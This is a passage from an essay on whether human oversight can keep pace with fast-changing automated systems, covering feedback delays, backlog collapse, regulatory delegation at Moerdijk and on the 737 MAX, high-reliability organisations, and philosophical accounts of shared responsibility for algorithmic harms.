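The law applies differently to two kinds of growth in capability. A system that only gets faster may go wrong in the same ways as before but more often, and more reviewers might cope with that. A system that takes on new kinds of task, or weighs more interacting factors, can usually go wrong in new ways. Its overseers then need new responses, and adding staff who can still only approve or reject does not provide them.

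The assumption about responses matters because some responses work for many problems at once. Shutting down a chemical reactor can deal with dozens of faults, so an operator who understands few of them can still keep people safe. But this approach requires that stopping be safe. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, points out that shutdown systems can work for process plants but do not suit every system. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a welfare office that suspends all payments until it finds a fault leaves people unable to pay rent.

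### When corrections arrive late

Marais and Leveson illustrate delayed correction with a ship in a narrow channel. The ship veers to one side and the helmsman turns the rudder. Because the ship is heavy, nothing seems to happen at first, so he turns the rudder further. When the ship finally responds, it swings towards the opposite bank. If he keeps overcorrecting, the ship may run aground even though he reacted to every error.

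A short equation shows when this happens:

dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − T)

Here x is the size of the error, and a negative x means that people have overcorrected. Without correction, the error grows at rate a. People correct it with strength k, but they respond to the error as it stood T days ago. For example, a benefits system might copy mistakes from old records into new ones, so that the number of wrong records grows at a rate of 0.5 a day and doubles about every 33 hours, while staff work from a report that is one day old.

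Without a delay, any correction stronger than the growth (k > a) would eventually remove the error. With a delay, there is also an upper limit on how strong the correction can be. Above that limit, staff keep correcting after the problem has gone and create the opposite problem, perhaps by cancelling valid payments. The error then swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

The course notes *Delay Differential Equations* prove where the limits lie for a delay of one unit of time. Rescaling their result for any delay T gives two conditions for stability:

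aT < 1 and a < k < ω ÷ (T sin ω)

where ω is the number between 0 and π that satisfies ω cot ω = aT. For errors that grow at 0.5 a day, the limits are as follows.

| Delay T | aT | Values of k (per day) that restore stability |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 0.25 | 0.5 to about 2.83 |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.5 to about 1.27 |
| 1.5 days | 0.75 | 0.5 to about 0.75 |
| 2 days | 1 | None |

Once aT reaches 1, no strength of correction works. At that point, an error grows to about 2.7 times its original size before the first correction for it arrives. The longest tolerable delay is 1/a, so doubling the growth rate halves it. If a were 1 per day, the one-day-old report would be too old. The range of correction strengths that work also narrows well before the delay reaches this limit. At the original growth rate, a delay of a day and a half would require staff to judge the strength of their response quite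 precisely, and they are unlikely to know a or T well enough to do so.

Mathematicians know this equation well, and Atay (1997), in *Stability, Feedback, and delays*, refers readers to a detailed analysis by Diekmann and colleagues. For organisations, though, the equation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a, k and T for a claims department, and real errors don't grow exponentially for ever.

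The conclusion also depends heavily on errors producing more errors. If they don't, a is zero and a gentle enough correction works however long the delay, although the errors still harm people in the meantime. Cigna's refusals seem closer to this case, because one wrongly refused claim does not cause another. The equation fits better where machines build on one another's output, as when AI agents add to faulty code written by other agents.

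An organisation can sometimes tolerate a longer delay if it does more than correct in proportion to an old report, for instance by predicting how far the error has grown since. But Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that when an error grows on its own in this way, any fixed linear rule can tolerate only a limited amount of uncertain delay. Rules that change over time can escape this limit. Overseers can therefore adapt to some extent, but they can't count on one fixed procedure to handle ever longer delays.

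### Collapse under a backlog

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, give a reason to expect that in some settings people's work will collapse suddenly under pressure instead of gradually getting worse. They started from disasters in which many small, familiar problems piled up. In one of these, at Tenerife airport in 1977, the crew of a KLM jumbo jet had to cope with a diversion, a limit on their working hours, narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. The captain began take-off without clearance, and the plane hit another jumbo jet, killing 583 people.

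In their computer model, interruptions arrive, wait in a backlog and leave once somebody has dealt with them correctly. Every interruption is of a kind that the team knows how to handle. The backlog creates stress, defined as:

stress = (backlog ÷ time in which the team wants to clear it) ÷ normal working rate

If a team normally handles ten interruptions a minute and wants to clear everything within one minute, a backlog of 20 gives a stress of 2. Moderate stress makes people work faster, which reduces the backlog. Beyond a certain point, more stress makes them slower and more prone to mistakes, so the backlog grows, stress rises and they get slower still.

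Rudolph and Repenning tested the simulated team with a surge lasting one minute. When arrivals rose by 100%, the team sped up, cleared the extra work and returned to normal. When they rose by 120%, the team collapsed and did not recover, even long after arrivals had returned to their old level.

Uneven arrivals of work could also overwhelm a team. Two runs had the same average arrival rate, but arrivals varied twice as much in the second. The team coped in the first run but collapsed in the second, failing within a few minutes after managing for more than 50. Even at the lowest variability tested, teams lasted anywhere from 78 to 15,000 minutes. A long record of coping is therefore weak evidence that a team has spare capacity.

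In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, verification capacity (H) falls once the backlog gets too big, so even a brief period when the generation rate (G) exceeds H can do lasting damage. A slight disturbance is enough to start this decline in a team already working close to its maximum.

The model depends on an inverted U-shaped relation between stress and performance. Psychologists first inferred this relation from experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and they still dispute it. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for urgent tasks that last minutes or a few hours, but acknowledge that studies of strain over weeks or months often fail to find it. The model therefore fits a control room, or OpenAI's on-call staff with 30 minutes to judge an alarm, better than it fits a code reviewer whose queue builds up over a month.

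It also assumes that nobody can turn work away. Rudolph and Repenning consider escape (cutting the flow of interruptions) effective where it is feasible. OpenAI's rule of pausing when an alarm stays unresolved is a form of escape.

### When regulators rely on a company's own checks

Leveson notes that organisations often deal with delay by delegating control to people lower down, who get information sooner. Regulators do the same when they set broad goals and let companies work out the details. Rasmussen saw an advantage in this, because people who know the equipment then write the detailed rules. But the regulator comes to depend on what the company reports, and in his words, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

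The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how this can go wrong. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Shell had once tested this and found it to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test. The liquid and the catalyst reacted, and pressure rose. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended. That trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

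Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), uses STAMP to trace the causes upwards from there. The operators heated the reactor when it was already too hot, but they had no training in starting the plant, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The engineers had set up the control software for normal running, so it was little help during a restart. Similar incidents at other Shell sites had not changed what people at Moerdijk believed. The Dutch authorities left Shell to find its own shortcomings, partly because they lacked resources. At annual inspections, they made a few spot checks and confirmed that Shell had the right documents.

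The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of this kind. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. In STAMP's terms, the constraint was that automation must never push the nose down so far that the crew cannot recover, and several controllers had the wrong model:

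- MCAS took its picture of the aircraft's angle from a single sensor at a time.
- Pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of their manual and the FAA had agreed.
- Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. They did not allow for the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.
- Key FAA staff had in mind an earlier and much weaker version of MCAS.

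The last item is a nearly pure case of asynchronous evolution. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, when it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, but the FAA's copy of the safety analysis did not reflect these changes.

Delegation helps explain why. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that reported in October 2019, found about 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees with such duties, or one for every 33. The panel also found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. More staff might have helped, but someone would still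 have had to put the fragments together. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

Correction also came too late. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

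In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, forbids managers to interfere with them, and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. The FAA also took back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

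These changes did not fix the wider weakness. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, auditing paperwork when it should have done more inspections. The Dutch authorities at Moerdijk had made much the same mistake. The FAA capped production and sent more inspectors into the factories. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, every other week.

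### Seeing drift before the accident

Researchers chose all these cases after something had gone wrong, which weakens them as evidence. Most organisations cut costs, bend procedures and change their equipment for years without a disaster. An investigator who starts from an explosion can always find a series of small steps leading up to it. Rasmussen made a similar point about human error, arguing that it is easy to find someone who broke a rule because people hardly ever follow instructions to the letter. The same objection applies to drift, and to some extent to STAMP, since we can describe almost any accident as the result of a missing constraint once we know how it happened. Leveson reports that her analyses found more causes than official investigations did, but this does not show that anyone could have predicted the accidents.

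Defenders of these models answer that some warning signs are visible in advance. Leveson proposes "assumption-based leading indicators". During the original safety analysis, engineers write down what must be true for the design to be safe, and afterwards someone checks whether it still is. At Moerdijk, this could have meant a standing check for any change in the catalyst. On the 737 MAX, checking against a record that MCAS moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees would have caught the change to 2.5. Neither check requires anyone to foresee an accident. Leveson contrasts such checks with counting leaks, a common indicator in the chemical industry, which she says would not have revealed the growing risk before recent major accidents.

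Rasmussen's approach suggests a second indicator, which is how each defence's failure rate compares with the rate the designers assumed. Somebody should test each defence separately, since neglecting one has no visible effect on the whole system. This works best in well-understood plants. For less structured work, Rasmussen wrote that finding the boundaries of safe operation still needed research.

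Both proposals need people to carry them out. A large system rests on thousands of assumptions, many of which change harmlessly, and someone has to spend time assessing each flagged change. Engineers may also fail to write down the assumption that matters most because it seems too obvious to doubt.

Some evidence suggests that looking for faulty control finds hazards that other methods miss. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts using HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, recommended 436 actions but missed a valve condition that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, later analysed the same design with a method based on STAMP. Leveson, who created that method, counts the comparison in its favour. However, the comparison covers only one plant and flaws that were in its design from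 the start, so it doesn't test whether anyone can spot drift in a plant that is already running.

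## What high-reliability organisations do, and the doubt that it is enough

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work every day and seldom had serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Most accident research instead works backwards from a disaster. Mathilde Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits their fieldwork with reinvigorating the study of high-risk organisations.

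In the high-reliability organisations that researchers studied, oversight had kept pace with fast, hazardous work. Critics doubt that other organisations can copy them, and some doubt that the observed practices explain their safety records at all.

### What the researchers saw at sea

The group began by studying air traffic control, a Californian power grid and two US Navy aircraft carriers, and later research included nuclear power plants. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe the carriers, which puzzled them most. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so, and half the officers left each year. No manual explained how all the jobs fitted together, and probably nobody in the Navy knew every job.

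Landings show how the crews coped. A landing aircraft catches one of four cables, each connected to its own engine below deck, which absorbs the force. Because it may catch any of them, sailors must set all four engines for its weight. A setting that is too high can pull the hook off the aircraft, and one that is too low can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, while as many as a dozen people elsewhere listened on the radio for anything out of place. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years.

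The carriers had a steep hierarchy on paper, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger. He did not need permission, and nobody punished him if he was wrong. Officers from different units argued over the next day's flying until they agreed, and a superior gave a direct order only if they deadlocked, which was rare.

In a 1991 article, La Porte and Paula Consolini described how such organisations switch between ways of working. In routine periods, people follow rank and procedure. When the tempo rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill. In air traffic control, for example, colleagues gather round a busy controller to look for conflicts he might miss. In an emergency, people carry out a plan they have rehearsed.

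### Five principles and an escaped fire

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), the psychologist Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five principles. The first three help an organisation notice trouble early, and the last two help it contain trouble it failed to prevent. They illustrate the principles with a failure at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, where a crew lit a small fire in May 2000 to clear undergrowth. The fire escaped, burned down 235 homes and caused $1 billion of damage.

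| Principle | A practice that follows from it | At Cerro Grande |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report small errors and study near misses | Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks |
| Reluctance to simplify | Planners check a risk rating again on the day | The crew's leader had rated the fire on the wrong scale, which made it look easier |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers follow what front-line staff are dealing with | A dispatcher would not release a fresh crew until someone declared that the fire had escaped |
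| Commitment to resilience | Crews rehearse worst cases and keep people in reserve | The remaining firefighters had worked for almost 30 hours when relief came |
| Deference to expertise | Decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | At 3 a.m. a temporary dispatcher chose to wait four hours for his supervisor |

The principles describe sensible habits, but they are hard to test. In the Cerro Grande fire, Weick and Sutcliffe find too little deference to expertise, because the dispatcher overruled the people at the fire. They also suspect there was too much, because others may have become less vigilant once a famous firefighter took charge. Both diagnoses are plausible, but if either too little or too much deference can explain a disaster, the principle does little to help a manager decide how much is right.

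### Advantages that few organisations share

The organisations in the original studies had unusually favourable conditions. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the staff worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", but Weick and Sutcliffe say that people in these organisations don't fully understand their systems. The two descriptions may refer to different things, since an aircraft carrier's crew can understand every machine on board and still be unable to predict how a day's flying will go.

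Training was long, and on the carriers it never stopped. Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as one huge school in which nearly everyone taught one job while learning another. Money and space were limited, but the Navy paid for months at sea solely for practice. Safety also ranked high because few other goals competed with it. In peacetime a captain can postpone flying in bad weather with few consequences, and air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart.

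The researchers also studied selected parts of these organisations. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts notes that flight operations were one unit of a much larger ship and did not necessarily represent the rest of it.

Carriers did not always run this well. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These totals cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew, so they exaggerate the improvement. Still, the 1954 losses came while the Navy was switching to jets and redesigning its flight decks, and crews had to learn the new procedures at sea. The researchers arrived three decades later, long after both changes were complete.

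### Perrow's argument that some accidents are normal

The Berkeley group was partly answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator made it appear closed. The operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

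Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in the long run. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if its parts are linked so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He sorted industries by both properties and drew a conclusion about who should be in charge.

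| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple, expected interactions** | Most manufacturing: central or local authority can work | Dams: central authority works best |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research firms: local authority works best | Nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons: needs both at once |

Complexity favours local authority because only people close to an unfamiliar problem can investigate it, and they need the freedom to try things. Tight coupling favours central authority because there is no time to investigate and everyone must carry out a prescribed response at once. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators must think for themselves and also obey without hesitation. Perrow thought no organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

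The high-reliability researchers replied that the carriers did both, with crews moving between hierarchy and local judgement several times a day. Weick added in 1987 that a shared culture can replace much central command, because people trained for years to see situations the same way tend to act consistently without waiting for orders. In the Navy, rank, uniforms and codes of conduct created this culture. Rochlin and colleagues thought the formal hierarchy made the informal cooperation possible.

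### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal seemed to favour the optimists, because the military had large budgets, strict discipline, many backup systems and strong reasons to fear an accident, and no weapon had detonated by mistake. If Perrow was right, the archives should still contain serious near misses, some of them caused by the safeguards.

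Sagan found many. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one. When the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at an air base in California. The Air Force fitted other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, then launched the test missile on schedule. Apparently nobody in authority considered how the launch might look to Moscow.

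In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or the equipment had failed. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had detonated, the radar and its backup would have been destroyed together, and it would have looked like the start of a war. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended these airborne patrols the next day.

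In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons for siding with Perrow. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several defences to fail together. Tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others. And people protect their own part of the organisation, which limits what anyone learns from a near miss.

A standard approximation in reliability engineering, the beta-factor model, shows why failing together matters so much:

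chance that all n checkers miss an error ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one checker misses the error, and β is the share of those misses whose cause affects every checker. Suppose each checker misses one error in 100.

| Checkers | If their misses are unrelated (β = 0) | If a tenth of misses have a shared cause (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
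| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

When checkers share even a modest weakness, adding a third achieves almost nothing. The carriers kept this shared weakness, β, low by putting the teams that set the engines in different compartments. Code reviewers who all trust the same automated test result have a much higher β, and adding more of them may mainly increase confidence in the code without catching many more errors.

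### The engineers' objection to both sides

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that neither theory can settle the dispute, because each can explain almost any evidence. Sagan's near misses could show that the country was lucky or that its defences held. That seems right about a simple count of near misses, but we can learn more from the details by checking whether whatever stopped each incident was there for that purpose. In the Thule crash, the bombs resisted an accidental nuclear explosion as their designers had intended, but the bomber missed the radar by chance.

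Leveson and colleagues mainly object that Perrow treats coupling as a property of an industry, when engineers largely choose it. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector could disturb another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow's table also predicts accidents poorly. Airliners are in its most dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has a terrible safety record. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some industries' positions from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants against him as an example of dangerous manufacturing, but this is less fair because he treated petrochemical plants as complex and tightly coupled.

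The same point undermines the reply to Perrow. If peacetime carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled, their success does not show that an organisation can master a tightly coupled system. The point also makes the sailor's authority to stop a landing less remarkable. He can act without knowing what is happening elsewhere because stopping a landing can only move the system to a safe state, and the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. More local expertise would not have prevented this, because neither pilot could see the whole situation, so the airport has to change its procedures or its runways.

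Leveson and colleagues add that both theories confuse reliability with safety. An English chemical reactor that Leveson had analysed earlier overheated even though none of its components failed.

Critics also question the method of the founding studies, which did not compare organisations with good records to similar ones with poor records. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether the practices they see caused the good records, because careless organisations may hold the same drills.

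The people making this critique are also promoting their own alternative, Leveson's STAMP model, and their evidence for it consists mostly of their own applications. But their objections to the other two theories hold whether or not STAMP is better.

### When the technology keeps changing

Stable technology may be the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. Leveson and colleagues point out that air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had undergone only a few major changes in about 75. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models every few months.

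Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is nevertheless less exceptional than its developers think. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They trace past disasters to six conditions that they also see in the AI industry:

- People underestimate risk.
- Incentives reward growth and output.
- Work is permanently rushed.
- Staff keep bad news to themselves.
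- Engineers assume that safe parts make a safe system.
- Designers leave the hardest decisions to operators and users.

Silicon Valley Bank is one of their examples of suppressed bad news. Its stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

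Kroll and colleagues argue from chosen cases and do not measure how common these conditions are in AI companies. Their most useful evidence that reliability can survive constant change comes from elsewhere in the same industry, where large internet services stay up although engineers alter them all the time. Site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps these services running, relies on an "error budget". If a company decides that a service must work 99.9% of the time, it allows about 43 minutes of failure over 30 days. Developers can release new features while some of those minutes remain. Once the minutes run out, releases stop until the service is stable again.

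The timing of the decision matters more than the arithmetic. Executives agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. They can still override it, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no such agreement to rely on. Managers heard their objections and launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues therefore hold that the freedom to raise a concern is not enough unless the organisation has decided in advance that the concern will count. The sailor on the flight deck has this backing, and so, on paper, do the OpenAI staff who must pause a model's work if they cannot explain an alarm within 30 minutes.

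An error budget also works only if someone can count the errors. A company notices within minutes that its website is down, and it loses money until the site is back. But a wrongly refused insurance claim may never be noticed, and the insurer saves money on it. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

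Measuring rare error rates takes time that fast-moving organisations may not have. If reviewers check n randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of a system's claim refusals are wrong, they would have to check about 3,000 refusals and find no mistakes. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work. If the company then replaces the model, the result no longer applies and the reviewers have to start again.

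The Navy treated a refitted ship as an inexperienced one. Crews spent weeks handling single aircraft before building up gradually to full operations. An AI company can similarly give each new model a few low-stakes tasks and widen its use as evidence comes in. This approach carries over well in principle, but it takes weeks or months each time, which limits how often the company can change models. Hurrying may gain less than managers expect. When Leveson and colleagues simulated a NASA programme, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because rushed work had to be redone. They also made the resulting design much less safe.

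### Shared authority and constant attention

People who think responsibility can be shared have good reason to cite the aircraft carriers. No single overseer kept up with the whole ship or needed to, because a dozen people with different jobs listened to each landing and any of them could speak up. Kroll and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, saying that such organisations spread the duty of safety widely while making clear who answers for each decision.

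People who think responsibility must grow with capability can cite the same ships, because the Navy kept attention and training in step with capability. Most officers and many senior sailors knew several other jobs well enough to take them over in an emergency. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed, but Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. They also found the Navy reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready, so the people who set the budget are largely responsible for protecting training time.

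## The case that responsibility can be shared among people and institutions

An aircraft carrier's crew shares responsibility for safety, and some people want a similar arrangement for automated systems. The worry is that when something goes wrong, each party can blame the others.

### The problem of many hands

This difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, long predates governments' use of machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

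An invented case shows how it arises. A fruit picker applies for housing benefit, which is open to anyone earning less than €20,000 a year. She earned €12,000 over the past year, including €3,000 in August, the most recent month. The benefit agency's software multiplies her August earnings by 12, reports an income of €36,000 and recommends a refusal. Four parties had a hand in the result:

- The developer tested the software only on people with steady wages, and said so in the manual.
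- The agency's director used it for every applicant anyway.
- The caseworker, who has four minutes for each file, signed the refusal.
- The auditor checks every year that refusals carry a signature, but not that the income figures are right.

The fruit picker wins her appeal after five months, and the agency pays the benefit she missed. By then she has lost her flat, and moving has cost her €3,000.

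Thompson rejects the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. He would ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he uses these criteria to examine common excuses.

The caseworker might say that if she had not signed, a colleague would have. But if that excuses her, it excuses each colleague in turn, and nobody is responsible. The director might say that he knew nothing about the fruit picker, but it is enough that he should have known such errors were likely. The caseworker might also say that she had no choice. Thompson thinks people who say this usually mean that they did not choose their options, so we should judge them by the options they had. She could not give herself more time, but perhaps she could have reported that four minutes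 was too little.

This approach identifies more responsible people than one might expect, but Thompson accepts that it has a limit. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm can far exceed what any individual did, and even what all of them did combined. Software can create the same mismatch by repeating one small mistake across thousands of claims.

### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and she identified four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how each barrier has changed with machine learning.

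| Barrier | What happens | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams and firms contribute, and it is hard to isolate the source of a harm | The mistake starts with the developer and passes through three other parties |
| Bugs | People treat errors as a natural hazard of software | The developer calls the income figure a glitch |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame a machine, which has no moral agency | The agency tells the claimant that "the system" refused her |
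| Ownership without liability | Firms own software but disclaim responsibility for its effects | The developer's licence excludes any losses to claimants |

Machine learning involves more people in building a system, because developers often build on models that other companies have trained, and those models are also the work of many people. It also makes blaming a "bug" a more plausible excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected the 6% of cases it gets wrong. However, somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and could have decided then what to do for the patients it would misdiagnose.

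Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies make software and institutions adopt it, rather than to anything inherent in software. They regard tracing a harm through reused models as a solvable technical problem. If they are right, people and institutions can share the work without making it impossible to find out who did what.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made a stronger claim, which is that sometimes even a complete investigation would find nobody to blame. His argument has four steps:

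1. We can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual takes over control, and with it responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
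4. Neither therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait. The error is not a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

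The fruit picker's case is not a responsibility gap, because her agency's software followed a fixed rule and the manual disclosed its limits. Matthias also moves quickly from the premise that nobody could predict an error to the conclusion that nobody is to blame for it. Under Thompson's standard for executives, a manufacturer is to blame if it knew that errors of this kind were likely, as the maker of a lift that learns by trial and error certainly does. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it could cover many of the important cases.

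Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), treating responsibility as a flexible set of practices. We can ask people for their reasons, judge what their conduct reveals about them, or impose consequences, and where one practice does not fit, another may. Matthias could answer that a victim who receives an explanation or a payment may still want to know who wronged her. The two disagree partly about what "responsibility" covers. There may be nobody to blame for a harm even when it is clear who must explain it, pay for it and prevent it from happening again.

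John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist, but he argued in a 2022 article that some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the only ventilator. People who face such choices may carry a heavy burden, deceive themselves about what they did, or pass the choice to someone else. Danaher thinks that leaving some of these choices to machines could spare people those problems. His argument does not excuse the benefit agency, which would have wronged nobody by paying an eligible claimant. Even in the ventilator case, people decide whether a machine should choose and by what criteria, and they can answer for that decision.

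### Making every contributor answer

Luciano Floridi is concerned with harm that arises although no single action was wrong. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ethics usually overlooks such cases because it concentrates on what people intend. He starts instead with whoever or whatever suffers the harm, and proposes a procedure:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Find the network of agents that caused it, which may include people, groups and programs.
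3. Make each agent, by default, equally and fully responsible, whatever it intended.
4. Correct what the network does.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent that can show it was not involved escapes the default in step 3. Floridi takes inspiration from strict liability, the legal principle under which the keeper of an animal may have to pay for the damage it does even if the keeper was not careless. But the responsibility he proposes is moral, and it may or may not lead to legal liability.

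Floridi's main aim is prevention, which requires common knowledge. Everyone must know the rule, know that the others know it, and so on. He gives the example of Dutch cyclists, who may ride two abreast but not three. In a 1948 case where a third cyclist had joined a pair, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that all three were fully responsible, because each could easily have put things right. Cyclists who know this have a reason to drop back when a third joins them.

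The same court had reached a different result in 1931. Boats could moor three abreast on the river Merwede, and a fourth had tied up alongside. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three could not easily move.

Floridi admits that his scheme can be unfair, since people may have to answer for something they could not have prevented. He accepts some of this unfairness as tragic, and thinks that advance notice partly makes up for it in other cases. He also sees a risk that people will become too cautious, or that careful people will withdraw while reckless ones remain. His remedies include offering incentives to take reasonable risks and assigning responsibility in proportion to each agent's ability to avoid the harm.

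That last adjustment fits Floridi's model better than the default does. He bases step 3 on backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. Backpropagation adjusts each connection according to how much a small change to it would alter the error, so some connections are adjusted more than others. By analogy, an agent's responsibility should depend on how much it could have improved the outcome, which is closer to the ruling on the boats. The caseworker with four minutes per file is in much the same position as the three boats that could not easily move.

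### Treating the organisation as an agent

Another proposal is to hold the organisation itself responsible, as well as its members. Philip Pettit defends it in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), where he discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual whose fault matched the scale of the disaster.

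Pettit argues that a group can have judgements of its own. Suppose three managers at the benefit agency must decide whether to launch the software. They agree that they should launch it only if it is accurate, caseworkers have time to check it, and appeals are quick.

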